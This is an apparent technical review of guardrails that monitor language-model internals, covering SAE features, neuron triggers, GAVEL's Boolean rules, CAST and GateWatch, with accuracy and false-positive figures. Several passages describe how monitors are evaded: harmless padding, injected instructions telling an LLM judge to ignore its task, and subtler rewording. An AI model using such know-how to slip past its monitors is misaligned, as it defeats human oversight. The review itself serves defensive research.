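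Bal built a small artificial model so that the right answers would be known in advance. The model compresses 32 made-up concepts into eight dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal then trained a good SAE and a deliberately poor one on the model, matched each of the 22 concepts to the feature with the nearest decoder direction, and presented each concept by itself 500 times. In the poor SAE, the matched feature never fired for 17 of the 22 concepts (77%).

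The abstract describes this 77% as a share of the features that passed the 0.90 test. The details in the paper contradict that. By the 0.90 standard, the poor SAE had recovered only 11% of the 22 concepts, and Bal identifies just one of the 17 silent features as having passed. The other results are much lower:

| SAE | Features that passed the similarity test | Of these, never fired |
|---|---|---|
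| Poor SAE, retrained | 18 of 22 | 3 (17%) |
| Good SAE, retrained | 22 of 22 | 2 (9%) |
| Public SAE for GPT-2-small | 7 of 83 | 1 (14%) |

GPT-2-small is a real language model, but it is old and very small. The concepts came from hand-written prompts about subjects such as beekeeping and law, and Bal lowered the similarity threshold to 0.5 because the concepts' true directions aren't known. One of the seven features was silent, so the true rate of silent features could be anywhere from below 1% to 58%.

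The two silent features in the good SAE had similarity scores above 0.999. In both cases, the artificial model had stored two concepts as opposite directions along one line, and the SAE had learned one feature for the line. SAE features can't be negative, so this feature fired for one concept and never for the other. Pushing it in the opposite direction still changed the second concept strongly and specifically, so a feature can be excellent for steering a concept but useless as a trigger for it.

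*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) reports that, across four models and thirteen jailbreak attacks, steering with SAE features balanced safety and usefulness at least as well as defences that work on raw activations. This is good evidence for using SAE features to change a model's behaviour, but using them as triggers needs separate testing.

Bal also found that one GPT-2 feature was the nearest match for eight of the 83 concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Some of these matches were weak, but someone who chose features this way could write the rule "cryptography AND law" and get the same feature on both sides, so the second condition would not narrow the rule.

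### What to make of Bal's advice

Bal recommends never letting the activation or absence of a raw SAE feature directly decide an automated action. In Bal's view, an SAE signal should only send an exchange for closer review, in addition to filters that check the model's output. The 77% figure Bal cites is weak support for this, because it comes from a poor SAE on an artificial model and concerns features matched by decoder direction. Aswal and Hudelot chose features by looking at the text that activated them, so each of theirs fires on something. For features chosen this way, partial gaps such as absorption are a more realistic worry.

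The advice seems sensible for other reasons. LLMSymGuard's best rule would block more than a fifth of safe prompts if used alone, but it might be useful for choosing which prompts to send to a slower, more accurate classifier.

Bal also advises repeating the checks whenever the SAE is retrained and recording which version of the model each SAE was tested on, and the evidence for this advice is better. When Bal retrained the poor SAE with the same design, changing only technical details of how the computer ran the training, the number of recovered concepts rose from about two to 18. Even the choice of Windows or Linux moved one feature across the threshold. Both results come from the artificial model, but they show that a retrained SAE can behave very differently even if its owner intended no change.

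### NExT-Guard

The results so far don't show whether LLMSymGuard's weakness lies in SAE features generally or in the way it uses them. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, got much better results with a different design. They read the features from Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen, an eight-billion-parameter language model used as a safety classifier. Because this separate model has to read the conversation, NExT-Guard needs more computation than monitoring activations that the chatbot already computes.

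To choose features, LLMSymGuard runs labelled safe and unsafe examples through the classifier and records each feature's highest value in each example. A feature's score is the average of these values on unsafe examples minus the average on safe ones, divided by the sum of the two standard deviations. The score is high if the feature is reliably stronger on unsafe text. LLMSymGuard keeps the 32 features with the highest scores.

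NExT-Guard is a linear classifier rather than a Boolean rule. As the model writes a reply, NExT-Guard multiplies the current value of each of the 32 features by that feature's score, adds up the results, and stops the reply when the total exceeds a threshold. Fang and colleagues call the method training-free because it involves no gradient-based training, but the features and their scores come from labelled examples.

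Fang and colleagues report F1, a score out of 100 that combines the TPR with the share of alarms that are real. F1 depends on how much of the test set is harmful. On a set that is half harmful, flagging everything scores 66.7, slightly more than LLMSymGuard's OR (65.4), while the eight-on-one-token rule scores 78.6. NExT-Guard averaged 90.8 on three sets of prompts and 84.3 on three sets of replies, against 84.4 and 77.7 for the classifier whose features it uses. Only the comparison with that classifier is direct, because LLMSymGuard was tested on different sets.

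NExT-Guard's advantage on replies comes from a single dataset. It scored 88.8 on SafeRLHF, compared with 63.2 for the original classifier, but scored two to four points lower than the classifier on the other two datasets. Fang and colleagues don't report a false positive rate at a strict threshold, so we can't tell from their results how many false alarms NExT-Guard would raise on ordinary traffic.

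Two of their other tests help explain LLMSymGuard's results. Moving the SAE from layer 9 to layer 18 raised F1 by roughly 20 points on average, and layer 27 did about as well as layer 18. This pattern also held for Qwen3-8B, a general model without special safety training. LLMSymGuard's SAE is on the very first layer, which probably puts it at a serious disadvantage. They also found that a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, performed about as well as the weighted sum, so the quality of the features seems to have mattered more than the method of combining them.

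The features may still lose information that the raw activations contain. *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?*, a project page, compares probes trained on SAE features with probes trained on raw activations. The SAE probes had a lower AUROC on all four models. On Gemma-2-2B they scored 0.712, against 0.949 for the raw-activation probes, and on Llama-3.3-70B they scored 0.949 against 1.000. On Llama-3.1-8B they scored 0.477, slightly worse than guessing, which suggests a problem with that SAE or its set-up. The project therefore proposes using a probe on raw activations to decide whether to flag a prompt, and SAE features only to help explain the decision.

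### Single neurons as triggers

A guardrail may not need an SAE if the model's own neurons are clear enough to use as triggers. Researchers turned to SAEs largely because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The usual explanation was that a network with more concepts than neurons has to pack several concepts into each neuron. Cammarata, of Goodfire, disputes this explanation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), an essay presented as a working hypothesis. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function if positive and negative activations count separately.

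In one test in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept only the strongest 7.8% of neurons on each token in the parts of a model that were in use, and the model's prediction error rose by just 2.9%. This fits Arora and colleagues' finding that neurons are as sparse as SAE features. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with the same limit on added error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. A rule that reads five or ten neurons would therefore ignore nearly all of those the model is using.

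A neuron's value as a trigger depends mainly on how many different things make it fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog), Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead studied what a neuron contributes to the model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is encouraging for people trying to understand a model, but a neuron that contributes only one concept at a time can still be a bad trigger.

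In their example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contributes the name "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who saw the neuron fire on password cracking and made it a trigger for hacking would also flag Bible study. The neuron makes this contribution only when its activation is negative, so a trigger that checked for a high positive value would miss both subjects. Owners would need to treat positive and negative activations as separate triggers.

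Using neurons instead of SAE features avoids the need to train and recheck a second network. It also avoids the kind of absorption that Chanin and colleagues described, which arises from training that network. Retraining the model itself could still change what a neuron responds to.

Shone and Dunlap tested neurons as detectors in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026). An AI agent or a simple search chose neurons using descriptions of what made them fire and what they contributed, without training on labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons could therefore suit a rule author who needs a trigger right away and has no data, but training a detector will usually work better if the author can collect examples of the concept.

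## GAVEL: hand-written rules over trained concept detectors

LLMSymGuard could use only the features its SAE learned, and its rules only counted them. GAVEL starts with the concepts a policy needs, trains a detector for each, and lets people combine them in rules such as A AND (B OR C). Rozenfeld and colleagues presented it at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference.

### From example sentences to triggers

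GAVEL's concepts, called cognitive elements, are things the model might be doing or discussing. Rozenfeld and colleagues defined 23 of them:

- seven directives to the user (buy, click, download, go somewhere, grant access, provide information, send something)
- three tasks (creating content, building trust, writing database queries in the language SQL)
- six behaviours (engaging emotionally, threatening, spreading hate speech, posing as a human, flattering, promoting conspiracies)
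- seven topics (taxation, incorrect SQL, electoral politics, personal information, payment tools, LGBTQ+ people, ethnicity and race)

It takes five steps to turn an element into a trigger:

1. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 writes 300 short texts that express the element. An example for threats is "You will regret this unless you pay me."
2. The model that GAVEL will monitor receives each text, with an instruction to think about the element while revising it. GAVEL records the model's activations as it writes the revision.
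3. For each token, GAVEL keeps the output of the attention mechanism, the part of a layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. It joins the outputs of 14 middle and later layers. In Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, this gives 57,344 numbers per token.
4. A small neural network learns to recognise the elements from these numbers, reading five tokens at a time. It outputs 23 probabilities, and several can be high at once.
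5. Each element gets a threshold. Its trigger becomes true when the probability exceeds the threshold, and it normally stays true for the rest of the conversation.

The instruction in the second step makes the detectors more accurate than running the examples through the model without it. When Rozenfeld and colleagues took activations from a different part of each layer, the average TPR of the finished rules fell from 95.5% to 82.3%, and the rule against racist content caught 31% of cases instead of all of them.

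Each training text is labeled as containing only one element, which may be a weakness. The example above mentions payment as well as a threat, but its label marks only the threat as present. This could teach the network to miss elements that occur together, a problem for rules that use AND. The effect can't be very strong, because 54% of the harmful dialogues that GAVEL detected had several elements active on the same token. The long memory also helps, since the elements of a rule can fire at different times.

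GAVEL adds less than 1% to the time Mistral-7B takes to produce each token.

### The nine rules

Rozenfeld and colleagues wrote one rule for each of nine kinds of misuse. In this table, "any directive" means the seven directives joined with OR.

| Misuse | Rule |
|---|---|
| Phishing | creating content AND (click OR provide OR personal information) |
| SQL injection (an attack on databases) | writing SQL AND incorrect SQL |
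| Reinforcing delusions | promoting conspiracies AND (engaging emotionally OR posing as a human OR flattering) |
| Anti-LGBTQ content | creating content AND LGBTQ+ people AND (threatening OR hate speech) |
| Racist content | creating content AND ethnicity and race AND (threatening OR hate speech) |
| Election propaganda | creating content AND electoral politics |
| Tax authority scam | threatening AND taxation |
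| Romance scam | engaging emotionally AND (any directive OR payment tools) AND (building trust OR posing as a human) |
| E-commerce scam | personal information AND payment tools AND any directive |

A linear classifier over the triggers could reproduce eight of these rules exactly. The exception is the romance rule, which needs at least one trigger from each of two lists. Once the model is engaging emotionally, the rule must fire on "buy" with "building trust" and on "click" with "posing as a human", but not on "buy" with "click" or on "building trust" with "posing as a human". No set of weights can meet all four conditions, for the same reason that none could represent (A AND B) OR (C AND D).

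Some of the rules also match legitimate activity. A neutral guide to voting matches the election rule because it is about electoral politics. A real shop's assistant would match the e-commerce rule if it asked a customer to enter a delivery address and pay through an app. An owner could reasonably want either restriction, but neither rule separates harmful from harmless conversations by itself.

The paper gives two slightly different versions of the phishing rule. The readable version has the directives "click" and "grant" and a directive about personal information. The formula in the list of rules has "provide" instead of "grant", and personal information is a topic instead of a directive. A message that only asked its victim to grant remote access to a computer would match the readable version but not the formula, so an auditor would have to check which version the system runs.

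### One rule in two conversations

The tax authority rule is "threatening AND taxation". If every trigger works correctly, it catches this scam at the fourth message:

| What the assistant writes | Taxation | Threatening | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A greeting from a supposed government officer | False | False | False |
| News of an unpaid tax bill | True | False | False |
| A request for a date of birth | True | False | False |
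| A warning that police will come unless the victim pays today | True | True | True |

In a harmless conversation, a user who has missed a tax deadline asks what to do. The assistant explains the tax rules and drafts a letter asking for more time. The taxation trigger is true from the first reply, but there is no threat, so the rule stays false. A monitor that reacted to taxation alone would have flagged this conversation.

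Suppose the same user then asks for help with a crime story in which a gangster threatens a shopkeeper. The threat trigger becomes true while the taxation trigger is still true from earlier, so the rule fires. Checking only the latest few hundred tokens might prevent this false alarm, but it could also miss a scammer who takes a long time to make the threat.

The threat element is also broad. Its definition includes intimidation through legal or tax consequences, so an assistant might trigger it by accurately explaining the penalties for unpaid tax.

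### Results on closely related conversations

GPT-4.1 wrote the test dialogues, each with 7 to 18 exchanges, and GPT-5 checked them. For each kind of misuse there were 150 harmful dialogues, and Rozenfeld and colleagues used 50 of these to help set the thresholds. There were also 500 harmless dialogues on closely related subjects. For the racism rule, for example, these included questions about the history of an ethnic group.

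The most useful comparison is with a classifier that Rozenfeld and colleagues trained to recognise each kind of misuse directly from the model's activations, without the 23 elements in between. These are the results on Mistral-7B:

| Misuse | GAVEL: TPR | GAVEL: FPR | Misuse classifier: TPR | Misuse classifier: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 95% | 0% | 100% | 35% |
| SQL injection | 89% | 0% | 99% | 3% |
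| Delusions | 90% | 0% | 95% | 7% |
| Anti-LGBTQ | 100% | 0% | 100% | 3% |
| Racism | 99% | 0% | 93% | 2% |
| Elections | 99% | 2% | 62% | 12% |
| Tax authority | 86% | 2% | 100% | 1% |
| Romance | 100% | 0% | 97% | 0% |
| E-commerce | 90% | 0% | 79% | 0% |
| Average | 94% | 0% | 91% | 7% |

GAVEL had an average balanced accuracy of 0.96, compared with 0.92 for the misuse classifier. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the true positive rate and the share of harmless cases a detector passes. Phishing and elections accounted for three-quarters of the classifier's false alarms. The classifier had higher balanced accuracy than GAVEL on SQL injection and tax scams.

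These results support Rozenfeld and colleagues' argument that detectors trained on a broad kind of misuse also learn to react to its subject matter. They don't show that the Boolean formulas caused the improvement, because GAVEL also used different training data, more detailed labels and combinations of concepts chosen by people. A fairer test of the formulas would train a linear classifier on the outputs of the same 23 detectors, since such a classifier could represent eight of the nine rules.

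GAVEL also did better than commercial moderation tools, partly because those tools have different policies. OpenAI's moderation service caught none of the tax, romance or e-commerce scams, but it caught all of the anti-LGBTQ dialogues and 99% of the racist ones. Meta's Llama Guard 4 had an average TPR of 79% and an FPR of 3%.

GAVEL's triggers may detect something narrower than their names suggest. In a separate test with GPT-4 as a judge, GPT-4 flagged 30% of the harmless election dialogues when given the definitions behind GAVEL's rules, while GAVEL's FPR was 1%. Without the definitions, GPT-4 flagged none of the harmless dialogues, but it caught 66% of the harmful ones instead of 85%. If GPT-4 applied the election rule correctly, many of the harmless dialogues did contain content about electoral politics, and GAVEL passed them because its triggers are too narrow to detect it. That would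 help accuracy on this test, but it would mislead people reading the rule about what it blocks.

### Results on ordinary conversations

Rozenfeld and colleagues also ran the monitors on 1,000 conversations that had no special connection to the nine kinds of misuse. They took some from UltraChat, a collection of conversations with an assistant, and the rest from DialogSum, a collection of everyday dialogues. GAVEL lost its advantage over the misuse classifier:

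| Monitor | FPR on related harmless dialogues | FPR on UltraChat | FPR on DialogSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | below 0.5% | 8.8% | 0.8% |
| Misuse classifier | 7% | 3% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 3% | 1% | 1% |

If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful and all harmless traffic resembled UltraChat, GAVEL would raise about 88,000 false alarms for every 94 correct ones, and the misuse classifier would raise about 30,000 for every 91. Neither could safely be used to end conversations automatically at these settings.

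The change is probably because an ordinary conversation can set off any of the nine rules, while the results on related dialogues appear to test each rule only on its own subject. If each rule wrongly flagged about 1% of conversations and the errors were independent, the nine rules together would flag 1 − 0.99⁹, or 8.6%.

Even a 1% false-positive rate per rule is hard to maintain when the window spans the whole conversation. Suppose that a trigger fires wrongly on one in 2,000 of the five-token segments that the detector reads. A 1,000-token conversation has 200 segments, so the trigger has a 9.5% chance of firing wrongly at least once. If errors are independent, a rule that joins two such triggers with AND has a 0.9% chance of firing, and the chance that at least one of nine such rules fires is about 8%. In a 100-token conversation, that chance falls to about 0.09%. UltraChat conversations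 are generally much longer than DialogSum dialogues, which probably explains part of the difference between 8.8% and 0.8%.

Real errors won't be independent, partly because the rules share triggers. Four of the nine rules include "creating content", and users often ask an assistant to write something. In those conversations, the trigger fires correctly but doesn't narrow the rule, so the election rule fires as soon as the electoral politics trigger does. Some of the 8.8% may therefore be correct matches to an overly broad rule, like the benign triggers in intrusion detection.

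Rozenfeld and colleagues don't report each rule's alarm rate on UltraChat, but an owner could easily measure it. If one or two rules caused most of the alarms, the owner could rewrite them or shorten their windows and leave the others alone. It would be harder to correct a single classifier this selectively.

### Differences between the tests

GAVEL's false positive rates vary between tests in the same paper, even for the same rule:

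| Rule | FPR in the main results | FPR in the comparison with GPT-4 | FPR in the test of different activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-commerce | 0% | 4% | 14% |
| Racism | 0% | 2% | 9% |
| Tax authority | 2% | 0% | 0% |

On 500 dialogues, a rate of 14% means 70 false alarms, while a rate that rounds to 0% means at most two. Chance can't explain a difference this large on the same dialogues. The e-commerce rule caught 89% or 90% of scams in each of the three tests, so the extra false alarms didn't come with more detections. Rozenfeld and colleagues don't explain the differences, but the detectors, their thresholds or the sets of dialogues may have changed between tests. Whatever the cause, the near-zero false positive rate in the main results is probably optimistic.

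Another reason for caution is that GPT-4.1 wrote both the test dialogues and the examples that trained the element detectors, so they may share stylistic habits that real conversations lack. Rozenfeld and colleagues also chose the elements and wrote the rules for the same scenarios that they asked GPT-4.1 to portray. Mistral-7B was apparently processing scam dialogue that another model had written, and its activations could differ when it writes a scam itself.

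### Other languages, other models and disguised conversations

The training examples were all in English, but the detectors also worked on Spanish and Mandarin. In four of the nine categories, the TPR in these languages was 86% to 98%, and the FPR was at most 2%. This is good evidence that the triggers respond to more than particular English words, which is an advantage over the text matching in Sigma rules.

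GAVEL also worked with Llama3-8B, Qwen3-8B and a four-billion-parameter Gemma model, using the same examples and rules but newly trained detectors. Smaller or weaker models sometimes gave noisier signals.

Rozenfeld and colleagues compared how well GAVEL and a GPT-4 judge reading the text detected disguised misuse. They padded harmful dialogues with harmless chatter, inserted instructions telling the judge to ignore its task, or had a language model rewrite the conversation to make the misuse less obvious.

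| Disguise | GAVEL: TPR across the nine categories | GPT-4: TPR across the nine categories |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless padding | 86% to 100% | 0% to 55% |
| Instructions aimed at the judge | 86% to 100% | 12% to 91% |
| Subtler wording | 71% to 100% | 56% to 97% |

GAVEL's design explains much of its success against the first two disguises. None of the nine rules uses NOT, and triggers stay true once they have fired, so adding harmless text afterwards can't make a rule false. GAVEL's detector also doesn't follow instructions in the text, unlike a language model acting as a judge. Keeping triggers true causes more false alarms, but Rozenfeld and colleagues don't report an FPR for harmless dialogues with the same amount of padding.

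The test with subtler wording is the most informative. GAVEL caught more than GPT-4 on average, but it caught only 71% of tax scams, down from 86%, while GPT-4 caught 91%. The tax rule requires a threat, and a subtle scammer can hint at trouble without making one. GPT-4 is several generations old, so a current model might be a stronger judge.

In another test, the model was supposed to give neutral medical advice but secretly promoted a particular service. GAVEL's rule was "healthcare AND (being deceptive OR promoting) AND (building trust OR role-playing)". It caught 73% of 250 such dialogues, compared with 24% for GPT-4, and flagged one of 100 harmless ones.

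All of these disguises target readers of the text or monitors in general, and none was designed to stop GAVEL's own triggers from firing. Rozenfeld and colleagues expect evading the triggers to be difficult, because a scam that drops its threats or requests may no longer work, but they leave the question to future research.

### A score instead of a yes or no

GAVEL can also give a rule a graded score, which lets an owner adjust its sensitivity without changing each trigger's threshold. For a rule that joins k elements with AND, the score is the geometric mean of their probabilities. GAVEL multiplies the k probabilities together and takes the k-th root. Here are four examples with three elements:

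| Probabilities | Do all exceed 0.6? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | Yes | 0.90 |
| 0.65, 0.65, 0.65 | Yes | 0.65 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.50 | No | 0.79 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.01 | No | 0.21 |

A Boolean rule with thresholds of 0.6 would fire on the first two examples. A score threshold of 0.7 would instead fire on the first and third, because two very high detector outputs can make up for a middling one, but not for one so low that the element is almost certainly absent.

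Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum with equal weights, so a threshold on the score is equivalent to a linear classifier whose inputs a person chose. The rule may then fire even when the explanation "all three elements were present" is false.

A missing element also lowers the score less in a longer rule. If one element has a probability of 0.10 and the rest have 0.99, the score is 0.31 for a rule with two elements and 0.63 for a rule with five. The formula covers only AND, but a designer could extend it to a rule with several clauses by scoring each clause and taking the highest score.

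GAVEL's graded scores rank harmful dialogues above related harmless ones very well, with an average AUROC of 0.99. This figure doesn't measure how well the nine rules would work together on ordinary traffic.

### CAST, an earlier rule system

Writing conditions over activations predates GAVEL. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) describes CAST, a method that makes a model refuse when a condition holds. For example, one rule makes the model refuse input about hate speech or adult content, and another keeps a legal assistant on its subject by refusing input that is not about legal advice.

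CAST uses two vectors. To make the condition vector, the designer runs contrasting prompts through the model, such as harmful and harmless ones, and averages each prompt's activations over all its tokens. A standard statistical method then finds the direction in which these averages vary most. The designer makes the behaviour vector in a similar way from refusals and compliant answers. When a user sends a prompt, CAST measures how closely the model's activation h lines up with the condition vector. If the similarity is on the chosen side of a threshold, CAST adds a multiple of the behaviour vector v to the activations:

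h′ = h + f · α · v

Here α sets the strength of the change, and f is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. To combine conditions with OR, the designer gives each its own vector and threshold and sets f to 1 if any condition holds. An automatic search chooses the layer, the threshold and whether the similarity must be above or below it.

Lee and colleagues' examples concern the subject of a request, whereas GAVEL combines different aspects of a conversation, such as a subject and a behaviour. According to *C-ΔΘ* (2026), the published implementation of CAST also checks its condition only while the model reads the prompt. It would therefore miss a scam that the model starts in response to a harmless prompt.

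CAST did badly in GAVEL's tests, with an average FPR of 60% on the related harmless dialogues and 61% on DialogSum. However, Rozenfeld and colleagues changed the method. They joined each long dialogue into a single text and flagged it if the activation's projection onto the learned direction was above a threshold. On tax scams this gave an AUROC of 0.08, so flagging low values would have given 0.92. CAST's search is supposed to choose between flagging high and low values. On e-commerce scams the AUROC was 0.94 but the FPR was 96%, which suggests a badly placed threshold. The comparison therefore probably underestimates CAST. Researchers still use CAST as a standard baseline, for example in *PatchBench* (2026).

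### Sharing rule sets

Rozenfeld and colleagues argue that AI safety teams are solving the same problems separately, without shared information about misuse. They want a public collection of elements and rules, like those for Snort and YARA. They have released GAVEL's code and examples, along with GAVEL Studio, a tool for writing and managing rules. GAVEL was still a research project in July 2026, according to SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals*, which reported plans to present it at the Black Hat security conference.

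A shared collection would make some updates very quick. An owner could cover the gift-card scams that the phishing rule misses by adding "OR payment tools" inside the brackets, without any training, because that element already includes gift cards. A scam that involved a concept outside the 23 elements would require new examples and retraining. Because one network detects all the elements, retraining it could also change the detections that existing rules depend on.

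To reduce the work of creating elements, Rozenfeld and colleagues built a tool in which language models write the rules, the elements and the training examples from a description of the misuse. They tried it on samples from three public datasets:

| Test | TPR |
|---|---|
| Requests for help with phishing | 76% |
| Politically risky content | 97% |
| Hateful content about ethnic groups | 91% |
| Homophobic content | 98% |

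These tests have no reported false positive rate, and a rule that flagged everything would score 100% on all four. The results show that automatically written rules can detect misuse in data that GAVEL's creators didn't write, but not whether those rules raise few false alarms.

The same gap would affect a public collection of rules, because a rule's error rates would differ from one owner's model to the next. Anyone sharing a rule would also need to share harmful and harmless test conversations, including ordinary ones, so that each new owner could measure the rule's true and false positive rates on their own model.

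## GateWatch: small logic circuits learned from data

GAVEL's owners write a rule and then train triggers to fit it. Spanioli and David's GateWatch instead takes triggers from existing SAEs and learns the rule from labelled examples. The learned rule has the same Boolean form as a hand-written one, so GateWatch helps separate the effect of that form from the effect of a human writing the rule.

### Choosing a few triggers out of two million

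GateWatch monitors Gemma-2-9B using a public SAE with 16,384 features for each of the model's 42 layers. Each feature has three triggers (last token, anywhere, at least twice), for a total of about two million.

To narrow them down, GateWatch compares how often each trigger is true in the two classes:

score = |share of positive examples where it is true − share of negative examples where it is true|

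If a trigger for offers is true on 60% of spam and 10% of other messages, its score is 0.5. A trigger with those two rates swapped also scores 0.5, and a rule can use it after NOT. GateWatch keeps the highest-scoring triggers and sets their number using validation data.

This score is a poor fit for rare harms. A trigger that is true on 5% of harmful texts and no harmless ones scores 0.05, while one that is true on 60% of harmful texts and 50% of harmless ones scores 0.10. GateWatch would rank the second higher, although a guardrail could use the first without false alarms.

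GateWatch also scores each trigger by itself. Suppose triggers A and B are independent, each is true on half of all texts, and a text is harmful when exactly one of them is true. Each trigger is then true on half of the harmful texts and half of the harmless ones, so both score zero. GateWatch would discard both, although together they identify every harmful text. Spanioli and David acknowledge that their ranking may favour AND and OR rules and miss useful combinations.

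### Three ways to build a circuit

A GateWatch rule is a circuit of gates, each of which combines two signals with an operation such as AND, OR or "exactly one". Spanioli and David limit each circuit to five or ten gates, not counting NOTs. For nearly every task, they build the candidate circuits from 924 labelled examples and choose among them with another 100. They compare three methods, called Compile, Search and Train.

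Compile rounds the weights of a logistic regression and converts it into gates, so 2.1A + 0.9B + 1.1C − 2.6 ≥ 0 becomes 2A + B + C ≥ 3, or A AND (B OR C). Because the full circuits can have thousands of gates, Compile then prunes them. For each gate, it tries replacing the output with "always true", "always false" or one of the gate's own inputs, and measures how much accuracy drops on the 100 validation examples. It makes the replacements that reduce accuracy least, simplifies the circuit and repeats until the circuit is small enough.

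Spanioli and David illustrate one pruning step on a circuit with seven gates. The final gate, an OR, combines "b₁ OR b₂" with the output of a NOR gate, which is true only when both its inputs are false.

1. Compile finds that replacing a gate that feeds the NOR with "always true" barely changes the validation accuracy.
2. The NOR now has an input that is always true, so its output is always false.
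3. The final OR becomes (b₁ OR b₂) OR false, which is the same as b₁ OR b₂.
4. The software removes the six gates that no longer matter and leaves one.

This kind of pruning is risky for a guardrail. If one kind of harm makes up 1% of examples, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 validation examples contains it. Compile could then delete the part of the rule that detects this harm, and the measured accuracy would not drop.

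Search looks for formulas directly. It uses symbolic regression, which tries many formulas and favours short ones that fit the data.

Train uses a network of "soft" gates. Two yes/no inputs have four combinations, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible gates, and each point in the network learns a weight for each gate. A point that is 70% AND and 30% OR outputs 0.3 when exactly one input is true. Blending the gates this way lets ordinary neural-network training adjust the weights gradually. At the end, Train keeps only the gate with the highest weight at each point. In this example it keeps AND, so the output changes from 0.3 to 0. Such changes can reduce accuracy.

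With a limit of five gates, Search averaged 80.49% accuracy, Compile 78.48% and Train 78.42%. But Compile was most accurate on 8 of the 24 tasks and Train on 4.

### Reading a finished rule

The simplest rule that Spanioli and David present identifies support tickets meant for the human resources (HR) department. Train built it, and it has a single OR gate:

1. The monitor takes the activations at the last token of the ticket.
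2. At layer 9, it checks feature 15,919, whose public label refers to employment discrimination and related legal terms.
3. At layer 41, it checks feature 11,269.
4. If either feature is above its threshold, the monitor classifies the ticket as HR.

This rule is right on 72.70% of tickets, compared with 62.03% for a probe that can use all 16,384 features of one SAE. Although the rule is about as short as a rule can be, a reader could still misjudge what it does. Few HR tickets are likely to be about discrimination, so if the layer 9 feature contributes much, it probably responds to employment matters in general.

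Other rules are harder to make sense of. The spam rule, which is 96.80% accurate, requires a feature for handling media and at least one of several possible signs of spam. Its feature labels mention insurance offers and online lending, but also citations in legal documents. A rule for recognising grammatical sentences uses features labelled as financial results and legal evidence. It scores 80.00%, slightly better than the best activation probe, but does not resemble a rule of grammar. The labels may be wrong, or the rule may rely on coincidences in the data.

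Readable rules can help people notice such coincidences, but so can other methods. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied a dataset of AI-written and human text and found that one of its most useful SAE features was for punctuation. This led them to discover that the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. But the tokens that most strongly activated an ordinary probe were also punctuation. Spanioli and David haven't tested whether people understand GateWatch's rules more reliably than a list of a linear probe's largest weights.

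### Accuracy on 24 tasks

The 24 tasks come from a collection of 113 that Kantamneni and colleagues assembled. They include spam, toxicity, paraphrase and science questions. For the activation probe in the table, Spanioli and David used validation data to choose the best of five probe types for each task.

| Monitor | Layers and tokens it can use | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best activation probe | Layer 20, last token | 83.84% |
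| SAE probe with 16,384 features | Layer 20, last token | 81.66% |
| Search circuit, at most five gates | All layers, all tokens | 80.49% |
| Unpruned circuit, 6,157 gates on average | Layer 20, last token | 79.17% |
| Search circuit, at most five gates | Layer 20, last token | 74.02% |

The Search circuits with full access could use 42 layers and every token, while the SAE probe had one layer and one token. These circuits used only 3.8 features and 3.5 gates on average and trailed the probe by 1.17 points, a difference that could be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 3.6 points behind to 1.3 ahead). With equal access, the Search circuits trailed the probe by 7.64 points.

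The unpruned circuits, which are rounded logistic regressions over at most 256 yes/no triggers, help explain this gap. They are 2.49 points behind the SAE probe, which uses a similar number of features (265 on average) but keeps their full values. Rounding, thresholds and a different choice of features therefore roughly account for those 2.49 points. Cutting the circuit to five gates loses another 5.15 points, about twice as much.

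Spanioli and David didn't test the other probes with access to every layer and token, and GateWatch's lead on some tasks might shrink if those probes had it. Kantamneni and colleagues found such an effect when they varied access to tokens alone. SAE probes beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets when both used only the last token, on 19.6% when only the SAE probes used every token, and on 8.7% when both used every token.

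Two of the ten tasks on which the circuits beat the SAE probe are weak evidence for other reasons. On AI-generated text, the circuits scored 98.84% and the SAE probe scored 97.81%, but 98.8% of the test examples belong to one class, so a monitor that always chose that class could do just as well. On toxicity, the task closest to a guardrail's job, the circuits got 88 of 99 texts right and the SAE probe got 84, a difference of only four texts.

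### What the Boolean form costs

Boolean logic itself doesn't seem to reduce accuracy, since logistic regression and three other classifiers came within 0.12 points of the five-gate Search circuits using the same triggers. On the triggers from the Compile and Train circuits, these classifiers scored 0.5 to 1.2 points higher than the circuits, so slightly better rules existed than the ones those two methods found.

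The near-tie is less surprising with so few triggers. Four yes/no triggers have only 16 possible patterns, so any classifier that uses them amounts to a list of 16 answers. With hundreds of training examples, different methods should mostly produce the same list.

Once someone has chosen a few triggers, the Boolean form therefore doesn't reduce performance, but its ability to express rules that a linear classifier can't doesn't improve performance here either. GateWatch scores triggers one at a time, so it may rarely select the ones for which that ability would matter. The comparison also can't measure how much performance is lost by using thresholds, since every classifier received yes/no inputs. Spanioli and David didn't test a classifier that chose its own few features from all layers and tokens.

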